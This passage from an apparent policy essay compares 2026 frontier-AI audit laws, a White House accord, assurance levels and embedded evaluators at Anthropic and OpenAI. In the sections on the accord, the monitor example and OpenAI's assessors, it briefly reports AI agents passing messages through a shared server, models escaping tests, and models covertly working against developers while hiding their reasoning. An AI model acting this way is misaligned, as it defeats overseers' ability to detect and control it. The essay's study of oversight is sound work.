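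Illinois added an audit requirement in SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. Audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), an independent third party must audit the developer's compliance with the Act each year and assess its internal controls for compliance. The auditor needs technical expertise and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. Another law firm, Latham & Watkins, calls these "compliance audits".

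The audit may go further than that label suggests, because developers must implement their frameworks as well as publish them, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). If a developer promises in its framework that two people will approve every download of model weights, the auditor has to find out whether they do, which is a question of operating effectiveness. But the developer writes the framework, and if it leaves out backups, the auditor has no promise to test and would miss the unguarded backup server from the weight-access example. A modest framework also makes the audit easier to pass.

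The audit also comes late. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of about 110 days between major releases. At that rate, an annual audit covers about three releases, and customers will already be using most of those models when the auditor reports. Before a release, Illinois requires only a transparency report written by the developer.

### How California's SB 813 changed

California came closer to requiring a conclusion about adequacy in a bill, SB 813, but then dropped the idea (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Early versions would have had the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. To be designated, a body would have needed a plan that ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk" from the models it certified. Certification would have given the developer a defence if someone sued over an injury. A later version weakened this defence to a presumption of reasonable care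 that the injured person could rebut.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a later version would have had a state commission write minimum and advanced standards. Auditors would have used the minimum standards to judge whether a system met California law, and the advanced standards to judge whether it substantially exceeded the minimum and reflected emerging best practice.

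The final law, enacted in September 2026, contains neither set. It defines an audit as an assessment of the controls "necessary for compliance with state law" and does not require any company to undergo one. By January 2028 a state agency must publish criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. California may therefore have auditors who can judge whether controls are adequate but are never required by the law to do so. The minimum criteria for recognition also refer to AI systems "in operation", so an auditor need not show any skill at judging a control before release. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity.

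Removing the legal defence was probably wise, because a certificate that protects a developer in court needs a criterion people can trust, and nobody had written one. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the outcome.

### Adequacy and adherence in the European code

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers that sign it to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. The review covers two separate questions, adequacy (whether the measures suit the risks of the developer's models) and adherence (whether the developer followed them). But the developer conducts this review and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Independent evaluators must normally test the models too, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown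 to be safe and for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator. Capability tests provide some of the information needed to judge a framework, but the code does not require evaluators to give an opinion on it.

| Instrument | Timing | What an outside examiner judges | The examiner's powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025, voluntary | The model's risks, through tests | Access that the developer provides; the European Commission can demand information under the AI Act |
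| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Nothing, as there is no audit duty | None |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Nothing, as there is no audit duty | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 2027, audits from January 2028 | Compliance with the Act, and internal controls for compliance | Access under rules in the Act, which also cover publication |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | SB 813 in force from January 2027, its criteria due by January 2028 | Controls needed to comply with state law, if a company chooses an audit | Whatever the contract allows |
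| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026, no deadline | Whether controls operate as intended | Whatever the company allows |

### "Operating as intended"

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, a one-page document. National Law Review describes it as a voluntary agreement with no penalties and no supervising agency. Each company agrees to run internal controls on its models, have an internal team check them, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board receive the reports. According to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outside auditor is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

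An auditor could reasonably take "as intended" to mean "as specified". For the weight-access control, the auditor would check that the software requires two approvals, sample the log, and conclude that the control operates as intended. That conclusion would be correct even if the backup server held a second copy of the weights. The auditor would be assessing implementation effectiveness and accepting the developer's intention as given.

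An auditor could also take the phrase to refer to the control's purpose. The accord names some purposes, including that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", and it calls for "robust" controls. Under this reading, an auditor would have had to fail the shared server in OpenAI's test environment, because agents could pass messages through it without exploiting any flaw. This reading protects the public better and has some support in the text, but it doesn't specify how reliable the control has to be. Taken literally, the purpose is that no model ever breaks out, which testing cannot demonstrate, and the accord gives no figure to use instead.

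The company will probably choose between these readings, since it hires the auditor and agrees on the scope with them. No agency can overrule its choice under the accord, whereas the NRC could overrule Southern Nuclear's easier reading of a loosely worded criterion at the Vogtle reactors.

The phrase also applies only to a control that is already running, so an auditor cannot give a full opinion before release. A careful auditor could address much of this in the contract by specifying the harm, the maximum acceptable risk, and separate opinions on the design, the installed control and, after some months, its operation.

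### What happens without a published criterion

Suppose a developer intends its monitor to flag an escaping agent within 30 minutes. Testers stage 200 escapes, and the monitor flags 190 of them in time. An auditor who considers 95% good enough reports that the monitor operates as intended, while one who expects 99% reports that it does not. Both reports meet the accord's requirements, even though neither auditor has assessed whether 30 minutes is soon enough to prevent harm.

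The developer can then hire the more lenient auditor next year. People at two audit firms have raised versions of this problem. Avani Desai, chief executive of Schellman, which sells AI assurance, warns in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour, because the accord does not define who may assess them or what independence requires. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. Both firms would gain from rules that favour established auditors, but the worry is sound. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards (Kumari, *US AI accord*), so they may fill the gap themselves, although they would then be writing the criteria for their own audits.

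The same gap affects government reviews, such as the White House's voluntary review of GPT-6 Astra. A Tech Policy Press commentary on the White House's plans to vet models objects to relying on the discretion of a few executives, but argues that a federal review staffed from the intelligence agencies and influenced by the industry would be no better. Published criteria would answer part of that objection, because critics could compare each decision with them.

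The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would address adequacy directly by having outside experts evaluate whether developers' frameworks keep catastrophic risks "within acceptable bounds", according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). Someone would still have to set those bounds. The British nuclear regulator publishes numerical targets for this purpose, but no AI regulator has an equivalent.

### Assurance levels measure confidence, not strictness

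The most developed proposal for private auditing comes from Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI for seven years until 2024. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits (Fortune, 2026). He and his co-authors define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far readers can rely on an auditor's conclusion.

Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the peak of current practice. At this level, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and mostly examine particular systems. At level 2, they get more of the company's confidential information, take less on trust and look at risks across the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the baseline for frontier AI and level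 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

These levels do not measure how demanding the criterion is. An auditor could one day establish at level 4, beyond reasonable doubt, that a company follows a lax policy to the letter. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own metrics and criteria instead of merely validating the company's, which partly guards against this. A reader of an audit report should check both the level and the criterion, since a demanding criterion can also be audited at a low level.

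Homewood and colleagues proposed a more modest compliance review in 2025, in which an independent reviewer checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Such a review is feasible now because the criterion is already written down, but it has the same weakness as the Illinois audit. Gomez and colleagues recommend an internal audit function, similar to the accord's internal team. Its staff could examine a control while engineers are still designing it, but outsiders have less reason to trust their conclusions because they work for the company.

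The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes two kinds of external assessment. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders check how the developer tested its model and whether the results support its conclusions. In a robustness assessment, they use their own methods. A confirmatory assessment requires fewer resources and can catch bad reasoning, as METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports did. A robustness assessment is more likely to reveal dangers the developer didn't think to test for.

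### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to place outside evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Six days later Anthropic appointed the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch training, follow decisions and talk to staff. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

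Embedding evaluators at a developer could help them judge controls that have no operating record yet, because the same evaluator can review a control's design, watch engineers install it, and sample its operation six months later. Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to verify that it complies with its safety commitments and to identify blind spots, which could include an inadequate design. But it acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators may see or how they should report.

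On the day of the appointment, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". Their minimum conditions, listed in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, are that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, that the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them, and that its pay should not depend on what it finds.

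Accenture has trouble meeting the condition on other business. In December 2025 it formed a joint business group with Anthropic to help large companies adopt Claude, so a damaging evaluation could hurt sales that both firms want. A reader who sees only a favourable summary cannot rule out that Faculty's staff softened their findings, although the business tie does not mean they will, and they may be very good at the work. Anthropic can add other evaluators, and it was in talks with METR, which would use its own funding.

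### Four narrower assignments at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors on 16 November. Their assignments appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Question | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would the safeguards detect it? | Six people for four months |
| METR | What misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run did its tests and monitors miss? | One training run, less than METR had proposed |
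| Transluce | Are OpenAI's alignment tests good enough, and do they cover enough? | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What does the inside of a model reveal during training? | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI linked these assessments to its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Two of them go beyond the accord's wording. Apollo will ask whether safeguards would catch a model that hides its reasoning, and Transluce will look for gaps in the tests themselves. Both questions concern design adequacy, and an assessor can start on them without waiting for an incident. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four firms will check compliance, meaning whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

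Assessors also have less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

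Informal access matters because specifications do not record what staff have noticed but not yet reported. For example, an OpenAI team saw agents passing messages weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. An assessor who could read internal discussions might well have learned of this and told the people responsible for handling incidents.

The rules on publication are better than those on access. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may remove confidential information but cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If a finding is based only on what an employee said, OpenAI must formally confirm it before Apollo can publish it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal.

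Employees may not want to talk, however. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. CNBC's account appears in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Even if OpenAI is right, colleagues who saw the dismissals have a reason to keep quiet, and assessors can't easily measure what they leave out.

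### When the developer pays the auditor

Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. The banks that issued the securities paid for the ratings and could switch to another agency. Critics see the same incentive in AI audits, and another commentary in Tech Policy Press draws a similar lesson from Enron, whose auditor depended on it financially. Similarly, Boeing employees approved parts of the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf while their employer wanted the approval.

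The usual safeguard is to ban payment that depends on the result. California's SB 813 does this for recognised auditors but lets them charge market rates to the companies they assess. Auditors must also report changes in their funding, and the state can suspend them over conflicts of interest. These rules prevent direct payment for a favourable result, but an auditor who expects to work with a client for five years still has a reason to avoid losing that client. The same pressure affected credit rating agencies, whose fees did not have to depend on any single rating.

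A pooled fund would deal with this more directly. The Tech Policy Press commentary proposes that frontier AI companies pay into a common fund for independent assessments, and Anthropic says that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The fund works only if someone other than the developer chooses the auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want a body modelled on the PCAOB that would inspect auditors and could revoke their accreditation. They want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard contracts that make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor.

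Evaluators funded by charity can also face questions about their independence. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, although it has accepted free use of OpenAI's models. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned its independence because of ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Disclosing such ties lets readers weigh them, and using methods that another evaluator can repeat would make them matter less.

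### Too few people who can do the work

Independent evaluation was a small field of mostly nonprofits when governments and companies turned to it in autumn 2026. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs "a viable business model". If every large developer needs an annual audit from 2028, the same few organisations cannot do all the audits and also work inside the companies.

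Accounting and security firms could supply many more auditors, and some have started to. Desai cites a joint offering from the American accountants' institute and the AI Underwriting Company, which combines a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. But she acknowledges that experience in assurance does not qualify someone to judge every part of an AI system, and that technical skill does not qualify someone to audit governance. Brundage and colleagues suggest forming consortia so that several organisations can share an audit.

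It would make sense to assign auditors according to what each audit must conclude. Ordinary auditors can check whether two people approved each download or whether a company filed its reports. It takes rarer skills to judge whether those two approvals would stop a capable thief, or whether a monitor would detect a deceptive model. A law that mandates only compliance audits could occupy scarce specialists with work that others can do, while whether the controls would work goes unexamined.

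### Starting before the methods are ready

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, has argued that AI companies should start with practices they can revise rather than adopt the methods of mature industries. There is a good case for this, since AI models change within months and a rule that specifies technical details would soon be out of date. The NRC's experience at Vogtle also shows that precise criteria can lead to a lot of wasted effort.

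Karnofsky's position is compatible with publishing a criterion, provided that developers and regulators treat it as provisional. The FAA wrote its special conditions for the Boeing 777 before anyone knew whether they would work. Because it had published them, it could compare them with the failures that followed and tighten them. An AI developer could similarly publish the highest rate of agents escaping from a test that it will accept, the evidence it will use, and a review date. If that limit turns out to be wrong, outsiders can at least see what the developer changed and why.
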